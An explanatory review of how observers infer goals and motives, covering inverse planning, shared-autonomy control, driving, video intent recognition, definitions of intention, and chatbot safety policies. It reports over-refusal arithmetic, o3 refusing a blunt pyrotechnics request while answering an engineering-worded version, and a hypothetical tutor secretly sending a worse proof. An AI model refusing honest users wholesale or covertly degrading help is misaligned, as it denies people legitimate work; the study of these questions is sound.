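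An earlier version by the same researchers kept only the goals for which the observed actions fitted a perfectly efficient plan. For example, a person on a grid might be able to move only up, down, left or right, with possible goals straight ahead, ahead to the left and ahead to the right. A first step straight ahead fits an efficient route to all three, so the earlier version cannot separate them. The new formula takes into account the extra moves needed to avoid that step, which are two for the goal straight ahead and none for the others. With β = 1 and equal priors, the goal straight ahead gets a probability of 47 percent and the others about 27 percent each.

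The earlier version also failed when people took roundabout routes. In one of Ramírez and Geffner's examples, a walker takes such a route to one of six goals, and the strict rule eliminates all six. The new version keeps all six, but it rates the wrong goals as more likely for most of the walk and identifies the right one only after the eleventh step.

The formula has its own weakness: it compares the best plan that includes the observed actions with the best plan that doesn't, without accounting for how many of each there are. If a goal has four equally good plans and only one includes the observed actions, the formula gives those actions a likelihood of 50 percent, although 25 percent would be more reasonable.

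The researchers tested the method on six simulated problems. In one, the observer had to recognise which of 20 words someone was spelling with blocks. With a tenth of the actions visible, the true word was always among the most probable, but on average six words tied for first. With half the actions visible, about two did. An exact planner took about 24 minutes per problem at that stage. A rougher one took under a minute but left the true word out of the top group almost half the time. A planner that kept improving its plans for about four minutes matched the exact one.

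Another of the six problems involved a hacker attacking computer servers, but it did not test adversarial recognition because the simulated hacker followed an efficient plan and did not try to hide it. An attacker who knew the formula could start with actions that suit a harmless goal, and the observer would confidently draw the wrong conclusion.

Yin, Lu and Mou (2025), in *Trajectory Prediction via Bayesian Intention Inference under Unknown Goals and Kinematics*, studied targets that don't cooperate and may change their goals without warning. Their method allows for a small chance of a new goal at every step. It also estimates a number equivalent to β from the target's movements, whereas most methods fix it in advance. In 500 simulated trials with 45 possible goals, the method gave the true goal an average probability of 0.34, compared with 0.17 for a method that assumed a fixed goal and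 a fixed β. Most of the gain came from allowing the goal to change, which alone gave 0.31, while estimating β alone gave only 0.16.

The simulated targets switched goals at random, which is much easier to handle than deception. People who change their minds still move toward their current goal, so their latest movements are good evidence of that goal, whereas deceivers move in ways meant to mislead the observer.

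### Shared control of a cursor or robot arm

In shared autonomy, a person and an automatic system steer the same device. The system has to decide how much to help before it can be sure where the person is going. Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms*, tested a system called BRACE with 12 people, who used a game controller to move a cursor past obstacles to a target. The system compares each push of the stick with the best push for reaching each target, then updates the targets' probabilities with the softmax rule and Bayes' rule. It blends its own steering with the person's:

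movement = (1 − γ) × person's steering + γ × system's steering

The level of assistance, γ, averaged 0.28 at the start of a movement and rose to 0.74 as the target became clear. Strong help from the outset would often have pulled people towards the wrong target, because early guesses were less accurate. On 194 recorded movements set aside for testing, the inference component was right 75 percent of the time after a quarter of the path, 91 percent halfway and 99 percent after three quarters.

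Participants reached the target in 98.3 percent of trials with BRACE and 72.1 percent without help. The rate was 92.5 percent with a rival system that intervenes only when it rates its own action as better than the person's, and 86.8 percent when participants set the level of assistance themselves. BRACE cut the average time from 8.4 seconds to 3.3, though a few participants still preferred to steer alone.

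The reason BRACE did better is less clear. Farhadi and colleagues attribute much of the benefit to using the whole posterior instead of a single best guess. To test this, they replaced the posterior with equal probabilities for every target, which lowered the success rate by 7.4 percent. This is good evidence that inferring the target helps, but it doesn't establish that a system needs to consider the less likely targets, because a system that acts on its best guess also infers the target.

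In another comparison, the success rate was 81.5 percent when the inference component was kept fixed after its initial training. Continuing to adjust it according to how well the steering worked raised this to 94.9 percent. The adjusted probabilities help the system steer, but they may no longer be accurate estimates of what the person wants. Anyone reusing them for another purpose, such as explaining the system's guess to the user, would have to check them again.

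The researchers also tested BRACE with simulated robot arms and simulated people. In a task with three similar bins, BRACE placed the object correctly 86 percent of the time, compared with 74 and 68 percent for two other systems. The only evidence about real people comes from the 12 cursor users.

### Driving

When two cars meet at a junction, each driver's best move depends on what the other does. A car that slows down may be about to turn, or its driver may just be reacting to the other car. In an inverse game, the observer looks for the goals that would make everyone's movements sensible responses to each other. Jain, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied this in *Bayesian Inverse Games with High-Dimensional Multi-Modal Observations* to a simulated robot car facing another car that was equally likely to turn left across its path or go straight on.

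The researchers compared several ways of using the evidence in 1,500 trials. The most cautious method used the whole posterior, choosing the manoeuvre with the lowest expected cost across both possible goals. Another acted on the most probable goal. A third, maximum likelihood, left out the prior and acted on whichever goal best fitted the other car's movements. For comparison, a fourth drew a goal at random from the prior without using the other car's movements. The table shows how often the cars collided when the other car turned left. The researchers counted a collision whenever the cars came closer than they ever did when the robot car was given the other car's goal.

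| Method | Other car reaches the junction first | Robot car reaches the junction first |
|---|---|---|
| Whole posterior | 0.0% | 0.86% |
| Most probable goal | 0.78% | 2.24% |
| Maximum likelihood | 17.05% | 7.59% |
| Random goal from the prior | 17.83% | 7.59% |

The largest gap is between the two methods that combined the prior with the evidence and the two that did not. Until the other car starts to turn, both goals fit its movements about equally well, so maximum likelihood picks one almost arbitrarily. It did hardly better than ignoring those movements.

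The benefit of keeping the whole posterior is smaller. The percentages in the middle column fit a total of 129 trials, in which case 0.78 percent is a single collision. The right-hand column is better evidence, since its figures fit 5 collisions against 13 in 580 trials. When the other car went straight on, however, acting on the most probable goal was the most efficient method, because the cautious car sometimes gave way unnecessarily.

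In a separate simulation, Jain and colleagues put one car behind another on a single-lane road and tried to infer how fast the rear driver wanted to go. If the front car was faster, they could infer this from the rear car's speed. If the front car was in the way, the posterior stayed close to the prior, with one peak for slow drivers and one for fast ones. This is correct because a driver stuck in traffic gives no evidence of how fast they would like to go.

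The researchers also gave the robot car a camera. In one test, all cars turning left were blue and all cars going straight on were red, so the colour worked like a turn signal. When the other car turned left and arrived first, the collision rate was 0.0 percent with the camera and 1.57 percent without it. A clear signal helps an observer a lot, but only if it is accurate. In all these tests a program drove the other car by solving the same kind of game that the robot car assumed, so real drivers would probably be harder to predict.

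### Video

People filmed in a kitchen or living room could have any of a large number of goals. In *IntentVLM*, Rahimi, Grislain and colleagues (2026) used two vision-language models, one to generate several possible goals as free text and another to select the one that best fits the video. They tested the system on IntentQA, a set of questions about video clips, such as why a man is pointing at a screen, each with five possible answers.

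The model that picks from five supplied answers was right on 85.2 percent of the test questions and 79.9 percent of a separate validation set. On the test questions, people scored 78.5 percent and the best earlier system scored 57.6 percent. The model's higher score doesn't show that it understands intentions better than people do, because a GPT model that had not seen the videos still scored 51.6 percent, when guessing would give 20 percent. The wording of the questions and answers must therefore reveal a lot about which answer is right.

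Results were much weaker when the system had to produce its own answers. The researchers scored each answer by how many words it shared with a reference answer. The two-stage system scored 21.1 out of 100 on the validation set and 19.2 on the test set. A single model from the same family, with no extra training, scored 19.7 and 19.8. By this measure, proposing goals and then choosing between them made little difference. But the measure is crude. "To get a drink" and "because he is thirsty" have no words in common, so the scores don't show how often the system was right.

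Rahimi and colleagues also assume that the people in the videos are not deceptive and do not pursue goals they can't reach. This lets them treat goals and intentions as the same thing, which may be reasonable for someone making coffee but is less reasonable for a student who asks for a proof and says they will study it later.

### Where fixed labels fail

The researchers wanted free wording because most earlier systems choose intentions from a fixed list. Many customer-service chatbots also sort each message under a fixed label, such as "cancel order" or "reset password". Fixed labels work well when everyone under a label needs the same response. For example, someone who has forgotten a password needs a new one, whatever they plan to do with the account.

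It works badly for the tutor, because the label "asks for full solution" fits students with either motive and so doesn't help the tutor choose a reply. Splitting the label by motive would not solve the problem, since many students want both to finish tonight and to understand the proof before the exam. Others start out copying and become curious halfway through, so a label based on their first message would be out of date.

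A list also leaves out any purpose its designer didn't think of, which was a problem with plan libraries too. An "other" category means the system doesn't have to give such a message the wrong label, but it gives no information about how to help.

### Chat assistants

Language models can describe a purpose in free text and draw on extensive knowledge about why people ask for things. If someone asks when a museum closes, a good answer might add that the last entry is an hour earlier, because the question suggests a plan to visit. A chat assistant built on a language model can often make this inference without a plan library. But it usually doesn't give a probability for each possible purpose, so the user may have to work out from the reply which purpose it assumed. For example, a tutoring assistant that adds a similar problem to try has in effect assumed that the student wants to learn.

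If a model's inferences about people come from a coherent picture of how minds work, those inferences should agree with its predictions of what people will do. *Large Language Models Show No Coherence Across Different Theory of Mind Tasks* (Muchovej, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested this with GPT-4o. In the story it used, John wants a piece of fruit. He is standing next to a closed box, and a covered basket is fifty steps away. Each container holds apples, oranges or both, and John may be wrong about what is inside.

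The researchers asked GPT-4o where John would go for each combination of likes, beliefs and contents, and recorded the probability it gave to each container. They then used Bayes' rule to calculate what the model should infer about John's mind from his choice, given those predictions, and compared this with what it inferred when they asked directly. A model can pass this test without agreeing with people. For example, a model that predicted John would walk towards fruit he disliked would pass if it also took his walk as a sign of dislike.

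In this story, GPT-4o's inferences did not correlate positively with the ones its predictions implied. In a second story with the same logical structure, about choosing between two film screenings, the correlation was 0.57 for desires, 0.03 for beliefs and 0.13 for both together. The correlation for desires is moderate, so the paper's title slightly overstates the result. GPT-4o did better on a more lenient check, which tested only whether the state of mind it inferred would, by its own predictions, have led to the observed action. It passed 81 to 89 percent of the time in the film story, but there were only two possible actions, so many states of mind could pass.

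This study used the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, and current models may well be more consistent. The result is still a reason not to assume that a model which predicts behaviour well can also explain it. Systems such as AutoToM avoid this kind of inconsistency by using Bayes' rule for the final step.

When the purpose remains unclear, an assistant should decide whether to ask based on how likely a wrong guess is and how harmful it would be. Suppose a wrong guess wastes five minutes of a student's time and a question takes one. If 40 percent of students who request a full solution want to learn, a tutor that treats them all as wanting to finish will waste an average of two minutes per request, so asking is better, provided students answer truthfully. If the chance of a wrong guess is below 20 percent, the tutor should answer without asking.

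A language model may not weigh these drawbacks, and whether it asks a question depends on its training and instructions. Training that rewards the reply people prefer immediately may discourage questions, because a question's benefit comes only with the next reply.

The tutor can also hedge, as the cautious car did at the junction. It could send the full proof with a one-line reason beside each step. A student who wants to finish can skip the reasons, and one who wants to learn can read them. If either student loses only half a minute compared with their ideal reply, hedging is better than both guessing and asking. It works less well for a student who would have learned more from a hint, because they will already have seen the proof.

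## Inferring the motive behind a goal

A tutor can be certain that a student wants the complete proof and still not know why. If students with two different motives are equally likely to make this request, then by Bayes' rule the request doesn't change the odds between those motives. Repeating the request or insisting on it doesn't change the odds either, unless students with one motive do so more often. Inverse planning has the same limit, since it may identify the goal with near certainty but can't use the actions to distinguish between motives that are equally likely to lead to that goal.

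A different situation can separate the two motives. Suppose the tutor offers a hint before sending the proof, and that 70 percent of the students who want to learn accept it, but only 20 percent of those who want to be finished. Starting from even odds, the probability that a student who accepts wants to learn is:

(0.5 × 0.7) / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.35 / 0.45 ≈ 0.78

If the student declines, it falls to about 27 percent. The offer is informative because a hint suits one motive much better than the other, while the full proof suits both.

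Accepting a second hint would raise the probability to 92 percent if it gave independent evidence. It probably wouldn't, since a student who took the first hint out of politeness may well take the second for the same reason. The test can also mislead the tutor, because three in ten learners decline the hint and would then be judged too harshly. Asking students for their motive is quicker but relies on self-report.

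### Helping and hindering

Many motives concern other people. Someone who pushes a boulder out of a corridor may want to get through, or may want to let somebody else through. In *Help or Hinder*, Ullman, Baker and colleagues extended inverse planning to motives like these. Their animations showed a small agent and a large one in a maze that contained a flower and a tree. The small agent was heading for one of the two, but about 40 percent of its moves failed. The large agent's moves never failed, and it could push boulders as well as the small agent. The large agent might want the flower or the tree for itself, or it might want to help or hinder the small agent.

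The model makes the large agent's reward depend on the small one's:

large agent's reward = ρ × small agent's expected reward − cost of the large agent's action

A positive ρ describes a helper and a negative ρ a hinderer. The size of ρ sets how much the large agent cares about the small agent's reward relative to its own effort. Suppose a push takes 1 unit of effort and puts the small agent on the flower, which gives the small agent a reward of 1. With ρ = 3, the push brings the large agent 3 − 1 = 2, so a helper has reason to push. With ρ = −3, it brings −3 − 1 = −4, so a hinderer would avoid pushing. To plan ahead, the large agent also has to predict the small agent's moves, so the model contains one planner inside another. An observer then uses Bayes' rule to work backwards from the movements to the motive, as in ordinary inverse planning.

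Twenty adults watched 24 scenarios. They saw each one cut off at three points and then in full, and each time they chose the large agent's most likely goal. The researchers compared their answers with those of the model and an alternative model that used ten visual cues, such as the distance between the two agents. The table gives the correlations with people's judgments.

| Large agent's goal | Inverse planning | Visual cues |
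|---|---|---|
| Flower | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Tree | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Helping | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| Hindering | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| All four together | 0.83 | 0.77 |

Visual cues were slightly better than inverse planning at inferring that an agent wanted the flower or the tree, because an agent that wants an object usually moves towards it. Helping has no single typical movement, since the large agent could help by pushing the small one, clearing a boulder or stepping aside. When the task was only to tell helping from hindering, inverse planning reached 0.73 and the cues 0.44.

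The cue model's weights, which Ullman and colleagues had fitted to the participants' own answers, also did not carry over to new conditions. After the model was fitted on scenarios without a moving boulder, its predictions for scenarios with one had a correlation of only 0.42 with participants' answers.

In one scenario, the small agent was already close to the flower when the large agent pushed it one step nearer and left for the tree. People took the push as strong evidence of helping, but the model did not, because the small agent would probably have got there anyway and a rational helper would have saved its effort. People often help when it makes little difference, perhaps to be friendly, and a model that counts only results will fail to detect this.

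A person can help someone as a way of getting something else they want. A classmate who sends the student a finished proof may be acting out of kindness or may expect a favour in return, and this model cannot distinguish the two motives.

### Intended outcomes and side effects

Most actions have several effects, and only some of them are the reason for acting. Levine, Mikhail and Leslie (2018) describe someone who raises a hand and hits a person getting up from a chair. Observers may blame someone who meant to hit the other person more than someone who was eager to answer a question.

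One way to separate a person's reasons from side effects is to ask what they would have done if an effect had not been at stake. *Inference of Intention and Permissibility in Moral Decision Making* (Kleiman-Weiner, Gerstenberg and colleagues, 2015) uses this test to define intended outcomes. The definition starts with the plan that best serves the person's desires and the outcomes they can foresee from it. The intended outcomes are the smallest set of these whose removal from the decision would change which plan is best.

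One way to tell whether an agent intends an outcome is to check whether the agent would still act the same way if that outcome were removed from the decision. In the trolley problem, a standard puzzle in moral philosophy, a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and someone can throw a switch that diverts it onto a side track, where it will kill one. If the one person's death is removed from the decision, the agent still throws the switch, so the death is a side effect. If saving the five is removed, the agent has no reason to throw it, so saving them is intended. In another version, the side track loops back to the five, and the trolley stops only if it hits a man on the loop. Hitting him is part of the plan and therefore intended, but his death is not, because the plan would still work if he survived. People find throwing the switch less acceptable in the loop version, even though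 the numbers of dead and saved are the same.

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) proposes a test for intention that supposes an outcome is guaranteed rather than removed. A person intends an outcome if a different action would be just as good for them if it were guaranteed to produce that outcome too. For example, Bob sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance, knowing that the fire will destroy Alice's car. If the insurer were going to pay anyway, Bob would have no reason to start the fire, so he intends to collect the money. If the car were going to be destroyed anyway, he would still want to burn the garage down, so the car's destruction is a side effect, even though he knows it will happen.

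That verdict may seem too lenient towards Bob, since by the same reasoning a man who blows up an aircraft in flight to collect the insurance on it does not intend to kill the passengers. Ward and colleagues accept this because they set out to define direct intent, a legal term that covers only desired outcomes. Indirect intent also covers side effects that are almost certain. Their definition is for identifying why someone acted, and it would be a mistake to use it alone to decide how much blame they deserve.

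People can also act for several reasons at once, none of which would be enough alone. Ward and colleagues imagine that Alice gives to charity to help people, to look good to her friends and to get a tax deduction, and that she would keep her money if she got only one of these benefits. Suppose each benefit is worth £20 to her and the donation costs £30, so giving leaves her £30 better off. If one benefit were guaranteed without giving, keeping the money would be worth £20, and she would still give. If any two were guaranteed, keeping it would be worth £40, and she would stop. Each benefit belongs to such a pair, so she intends all three. Giving also signs her up for a newsletter, but adding that to the guaranteed outcomes would never change her decision, so it is a side effect. A student who wants both to understand the proof and to get to bed is in a similar position.

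A tutor could apply the definition by imagining that the teacher cancelled the assignment. A student who only wanted to be finished would lose interest in the proof, while one who wanted to learn might still ask for it. Both may foresee that reading a solution gives them less practice than writing one, but neither asks for the proof in order to avoid practice.

An observer can sometimes test for a motive by experiment. Ward and colleagues discuss a program that learned to play a video game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. Running right was equally good evidence that the program was trying to get the coin or to reach the end. When researchers put the coin directly in front of the program, it still ran to the end, so getting the coin had not been its reason. A version trained with coins in varied places did change course.

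Under strict assumptions, watching for such changes gives the same answer as the definition. One assumption is that the agent always responds in the best way to the changed situation, which a tired student may not do. The student may also infer something from the change itself. If asked "the deadline has moved, do you still want this?", they may conclude that the tutor suspects them of copying, and answer accordingly.

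### The same act with different motives

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues also modelled observers who don't know what the person values. The observer starts with probabilities for different desires, such as valuing all lives equally, putting loved ones first or wanting someone dead. The model draws a set of desires at random, works out what a person with those desires would do, and discards the set if the result doesn't match what happened. The remaining sets show which desires and intentions are probable.

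If a man diverts a trolley away from one stranger and onto two, people are inclined to suspect that he wanted to kill the two. If the one person was his brother, they conclude instead that he puts his family first. The act and the number of deaths are the same, but the relationship makes another motive much more plausible. A tutor could also use circumstances to infer a student's motive. A request for a full proof is better evidence that the student wants to learn if they have an exam on the topic next week.

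The researchers tested the model on 100 people, who read trolley stories with 11 different arrangements of victims. In every arrangement, people thought it more likely that the man had acted to save those on one track than to kill those on the other. The model reproduces this by starting with a low probability that anyone wants a stranger dead. Its correlation with people's answers was 0.97, but it had five adjustable numbers for a small set of similar stories, which makes the close fit less impressive. With three, the correlation was still 0.95. As with the maze experiments, these correlations measure only agreement with other observers.

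### People who hide their motives

All these methods assume that people respond to a situation as their motives would suggest. The hint test works less well if students discover that anyone who accepts a hint gets the full proof soon after. If 60 percent of those who want to be finished now accept the hint, the probability that a student who accepts it wants to learn rises only from 50 to 54 percent.

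For a student this matters little, but people also ask general-purpose chatbots for information that could hurt someone. A question about how thieves steal cars might come from a security consultant, a crime novelist or a thief. All three want a description of the methods, and a thief can easily claim to be writing a novel.

Clues in the wording are of limited use when few people have bad aims. Suppose one in 1,000 of the people who ask is a thief, and thieves are ten times as likely as others to use a certain phrase. Only about 1 percent of the people who use the phrase are thieves, so a chatbot that refuses them all turns away roughly a hundred honest people for every thief. Refusing them all might be justified if the information could help someone kill thousands, but hardly if it could only help someone steal a car. Thieves can also learn to avoid the phrase.

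### Judging the answer instead of the person

Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, proposed a way for OpenAI's chatbots to depend less on guessing users' motives. OpenAI had trained earlier models to decide whether a request was acceptable and then either answer it fully or refuse. The researchers gave one of them, o3, two requests for the same technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic material from a distance. It answered the one that read like an engineering problem and refused the blunter one. The information could do the same harm in either case, so o3's decision depended on the wording.

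Their alternative, safe completion, judges the answer. The model first learns from examples to choose between a full answer, a general answer without operational detail, and a refusal that offers something safer. It then goes through reinforcement learning, in which it produces answers and a score steers it towards better ones. The score is:

reward = helpfulness × safety

Both factors run from 0 to 1. A detailed answer that seriously breaks the safety policy scores zero overall, however helpful it is, because its safety factor is 0. A bare refusal is safe but scores low on helpfulness. A general answer with 0.6 for helpfulness and 1 for safety scores higher than both. The policy rules out answers that would materially lower the barrier to harm, so the consultant, the novelist and the thief should all get a broad overview of well-known methods of car theft, without working instructions.

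Motive still matters. If a user states plainly that they want to hurt someone, the policy requires the model to refuse even general information. The user's aims also affect the helpfulness score, which gives credit for alternatives that serve their underlying goals. The main change is that an innocent-looking purpose no longer justifies giving dangerous detail.

Yuan and colleagues tested safe completion on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from real ChatGPT use. GPT-5, which OpenAI had trained with this method, gave safe answers more often than o3, by 9 percentage points on dual-use requests (those that could serve good or bad purposes) and 10 on malicious ones. GPT-5 was also a stronger model in other ways, so this training may not explain the whole gain.

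A controlled comparison of two models that differed only in their safety training provides better evidence. Safe-completion training improved safety on dual-use requests. On malicious requests, safety was about the same overall but slightly worse for those about illegal activity. The improvement in helpfulness was much clearer than the improvement in safety. Human reviewers who had not seen OpenAI's policy rated 90 percent of the safe-completion model's answers safe, against 87 percent for the refusal-trained model. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful in 53 percent of comparisons and the refusal-trained model's in 30 percent.

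### Objections and the position in 2026

The policy also hinders honest professionals, since a technician who runs licensed firework displays may need the figures it withholds. GPT-5 answered the pyrotechnics request by pointing to safety standards and manufacturers' data, which is reasonable advice but slower to use. A service that checked the technician's licence could give more detail, but it would then be judging the person again, though with better evidence than a claim in a message.

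A general answer may also be unsafe. In *OpenSafeIntent*, Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026) wrote 115 sets of requests, each with a benign, a dual-use and a malicious version of the same task, and gave them to 20 models. When models responded to a dual-use request with general information on the original topic, 58 percent of the answers were unsafe, compared with 52 percent of direct answers. General information can still reveal a weak point or explain why a method works. When models turned the request into a safer task and gave concrete help with that, 19 percent of the answers were unsafe. This gap casts doubt on vagueness as a safeguard, but it does not prove that turning requests into safer tasks is three times safer, because the models chose how to respond and may have given general answers mainly to the riskier requests.

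The wording of a request also still affected whether models answered safely. The researchers tested five phrasings of each dual-use request, and on average models answered all five safely in only 53 percent of the sets. In 25 percent, some phrasings got safe answers and others did not. When GPT-5.4, a later OpenAI model, had given unsafe detail in answer to a request, it often chose a limited answer or a refusal if the researchers asked it to pick a strategy for the same request. For such a model, better guesses about the user's motive would not solve the problem of unsafe answers.

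These percentages are rough. Language models wrote most of the requests and graded the answers, and on dual-use requests the grader's harm scores were further from the human average than a single person's scores typically were. The test also used single messages, so it did not cover people who collect harmless-looking pieces of information over a long conversation. "Intent" here means the purpose the wording suggests. A person with bad aims can send the benign version, so a model should adjust its help to the wording only if a full answer to the benign version would be safe to give to anyone.

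Some researchers want to improve refusals rather than move away from them. *ALTSTEER* (2026) still distinguishes requests that a model should answer from those it should refuse, but tries to make the refusals more useful by adding explanations and safer alternatives.

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how its models should behave. The October 2025 version told them to follow instructions except in categories that require refusal or safe completion (OpenAI, 2025). A year later, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* put more emphasis on understanding human intentions, so that models can use good judgment when their instructions don't cover a situation. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), a new subsection explains how models should use conversations, memories and other context to infer what people intend. The revised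 Spec also tells models to limit harm by considering the foreseeable consequences of their actions.

An AI system can consistently use inferred intentions to decide how to help and likely consequences to decide what to withhold, because a wrong guess about a student's motive wastes a few minutes, while a wrong guess about a stranger who asks for dangerous instructions could lead to deaths. It is uncertain whether OpenAI's revised Model Spec will change much. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) judged it similar in practice to the previous version. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026) that OpenAI said its current models did not yet fully follow it.

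The new Spec also limits what a model should do with its guesses. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". If a user is about to send an angry email, the model can point out that they may regret it, but should not treat its prediction of regret as the user's decision. By this standard, an AI tutor that suspects a student of copying can mention the exam and offer a hint, but should not quietly send a worse proof.

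## When the same behaviour fits several explanations

Inverse planning, plan recognition and tests for motive all depend on a model of how people act on what they want. If that model is wrong, an observer can predict someone's actions accurately and still be mistaken about what they want.

### Predicting behaviour and inferring what lies behind it

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023), in *The Inversion Problem*, argue that many widely used algorithms have this fault. Their argument has four premises:

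1. Algorithms that learn from records of human behaviour learn to predict that behaviour.
2. The people who build them usually want to know something else, such as what users would enjoy or what an expert knows. These are mental states, and the records don't contain them.
3. Behaviour departs from mental states in systematic ways, because people act on impulse, out of habit or when they are tired.
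4. More records of the same kind improve the predictions but leave these departures in place.

They conclude that builders need a theory of how mental states produce behaviour, so that an algorithm can infer mental states from behaviour. They call this an inversion problem and compare it to sonar. A submarine's instruments record only how long a sound takes to return. The crew can convert that time into a distance because physicists know how fast sound travels through water of a given temperature, pressure and salinity.

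Their main example is an imaginary smart pantry that tracks what its owner eats and orders more of it. The owner can't resist crisps, so they have been buying only a few small bags. The pantry records how fast the crisps disappear and orders large bags, then more of them. It correctly predicts what the owner will eat, but the owner now eats more crisps than they want to. Another year of records would improve its predictions without fixing this problem.

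A tired radiologist's diagnosis may not reflect what the radiologist knows. Developers usually train X-ray software on radiologists' diagnoses because they rarely have an independent record of what was wrong with the patient. Radiologists' errors may be as much as 25 percent more common at the end of a shift than at the beginning, so software that copies their diagnoses also learns some of their errors. In 2023, Kleinberg and colleagues knew of no system for automating medical judgments that accounted for fatigue. Developers typically didn't record how long the radiologist had been working.

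The second premise doesn't hold for everyone. A company that only wants clicks has no inversion problem, because it measures clicks directly. Much psychological research supports the third premise, but whether such departures distort a large commercial system is a separate question.

In *Automating Automaticity* (2023), Agan, Davenport and colleagues audited two Facebook algorithms. News Feed ranks friends' posts and learns from what users do as they scroll. People You May Know suggests new friends and learns from users' decisions about whom to add. In a survey of 300 people, users said they took more care over adding friends than reacting to posts. Psychologists have found that people favour their own group more when they act without thinking, so the researchers expected more of this bias in News Feed.

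Interviewers recorded the first 60 posts in the News Feeds of 662 American users, who rated how much they wanted to see each post from a person. News Feed ranked posts by friends of another race lower, even when users wanted to see them just as much. On average, own-race posts in the bottom quarter of users' ratings ranked nearly as high as other-race posts in the next quarter up. The researchers also recorded friend suggestions for 436 of these users and detected no bias in them. They found the same pattern in India, where they compared Hindus and Muslims.

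The argument predicts this, but other explanations are possible. The two algorithms differ in many ways, as Agan and colleagues acknowledge, and outsiders don't know exactly how either works. Users also rated posts by how much they wanted to see them, but rated suggested friends by how familiar they were with them. Some users may also have overstated their interest in posts by friends of another race. The researchers doubt this, partly because none of the 50 participants they asked had guessed that the study was about race.

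The same researchers' laboratory experiments isolate the effect of haste better, but their results are mixed. In the first, 981 people chose films apparently recommended by strangers whose names suggested their race and gender. People with plenty of time were 1.4 percentage points more likely to choose a film if the stranger belonged to their own group, and people in a hurry were 3.1 points more likely. In the second, with 753 white men, the difference was under one point and not statistically significant in either condition.

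The researchers then trained algorithms on these choices. In both experiments, the algorithm trained on hurried choices favoured a user's own group more. It moved own-group recommendations up by 2.7 places in the first experiment, compared with about 1 for the algorithm trained on unhurried choices, and by 3.3 places in the second, compared with 1.9. But an algorithm averages over many choices, so it can turn a chance difference in its training data into a consistent difference in its rankings. The second experiment is therefore weak evidence that haste makes people more biased. Agan et al. (2025) registered further online experiments to test the idea, also under the title *Automating Automaticity*.

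Kleinberg and colleagues also cite experiments in which people who left social media became happier, which suggests that the feeds weren't giving them what they wanted. In a more recent study, *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State* (Allcott et al., 2025), people who left Facebook for the six weeks before an election improved by only 0.06 standard deviations on an index of happiness, depression and anxiety, compared with people who left for just the first week. Facebook may well misjudge what its users want, but the average harm to their mood seems slight.

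### One choice, three explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that an observer can't determine what someone wants, even from a complete record of their behaviour, without assuming something about how that person plans.

They describe a person as a pair. The reward function, R, gives each action in each situation a number for how much the person wants it. The planner, p, turns those wants into behaviour, and includes all of the person's skill, biases and mistakes. The behaviour, π, is the result:

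p(R) = π

An observer sees a person's behaviour (π) and wants to find what the person is trying to achieve (R), but doesn't know how the person turns goals into actions (p). It is like being told that two numbers multiply to 12 and having to name one of them.

Suppose someone takes a bag of crisps from a shelf that also holds apples. At least three descriptions of this person fit:

| Person | Value of crisps | Value of an apple | How they choose | What they take |
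|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 1 | 0 | Takes whatever has the highest value | Crisps |
| Anti-rational | −1 | 0 | Takes whatever has the lowest value | Crisps |
| Habitual | 0 | 0 | Always takes crisps | Crisps |

A pantry that orders more crisps would please the rational person, harm the anti-rational one and make no difference to the habitual one.

Watching for longer doesn't help an observer choose between the three explanations. If someone moves the crisps to a high shelf, the rational person fetches a ladder to reach what they like. The anti-rational person is just as good at getting what they dislike, so they fetch a ladder too, and the third person may do so out of habit. Because all three explanations make the behaviour equally likely, an observer who starts out 98 percent sure that the person is rational will still be 98 percent sure after watching them eat a thousand bags.

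The general proof pairs any set of wants with a planner that ignores wants and always produces the observed behaviour, π. That pair fits the behaviour perfectly, so the behaviour rules out no set of wants. Armstrong and Mindermann add that an assistant with no assumptions about the planner can't avoid large losses by acting cautiously. Whatever it does, its loss under some set of wants is at least half the worst possible loss.

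### Why preferring simple explanations doesn't help

Hardly anyone would take the anti-rational person seriously. Scientists often use Occam's razor to reject far-fetched theories in favour of simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann tested this principle by measuring an explanation's simplicity as the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

Any explanation that fits the behaviour must contain enough information to generate it, and the three in the table contain almost nothing else. Written as a program, the explanation for the habitual person stores the behaviour and adds a rule to follow it regardless of what the person wants. The one for the rational person stores the behaviour, adds a desire for exactly that behaviour, and then picks the most wanted action. The anti-rational version needs only two extra minus signs. All three are therefore about as short as any explanation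 of the behaviour can be.

A realistic explanation has to be longer, because it must specify which actions were mistakes and how large the mistakes were. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of what these people wanted would have to include such details. An observer using Occam's razor would choose the shorter explanation, in which they wanted to pay exactly what they paid and never made a mistake. Even if the observer somehow found the realistic explanation, they could reverse both the wants and the planner to get an opposite explanation of almost the same length.

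This part of the result is less certain than the proof that behaviour alone is not enough. It depends on using a "reasonable" programming language, and Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that realistic explanations are longer. Their evidence is that views of what counts as rational differ between cultures, between individuals and even within one person over time, and that nobody has found a short rule for telling wants from mistakes. They also considered other measures of simplicity. Counting a program's running time makes little difference. Requiring the wants and the planner to be about equally complex would exclude the three explanations in the table but let in others just as absurd.

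Even so, people constantly judge what others want, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation, such as that people usually try to get what they want. An AI system needs such assumptions too, and its designers have to supply them.

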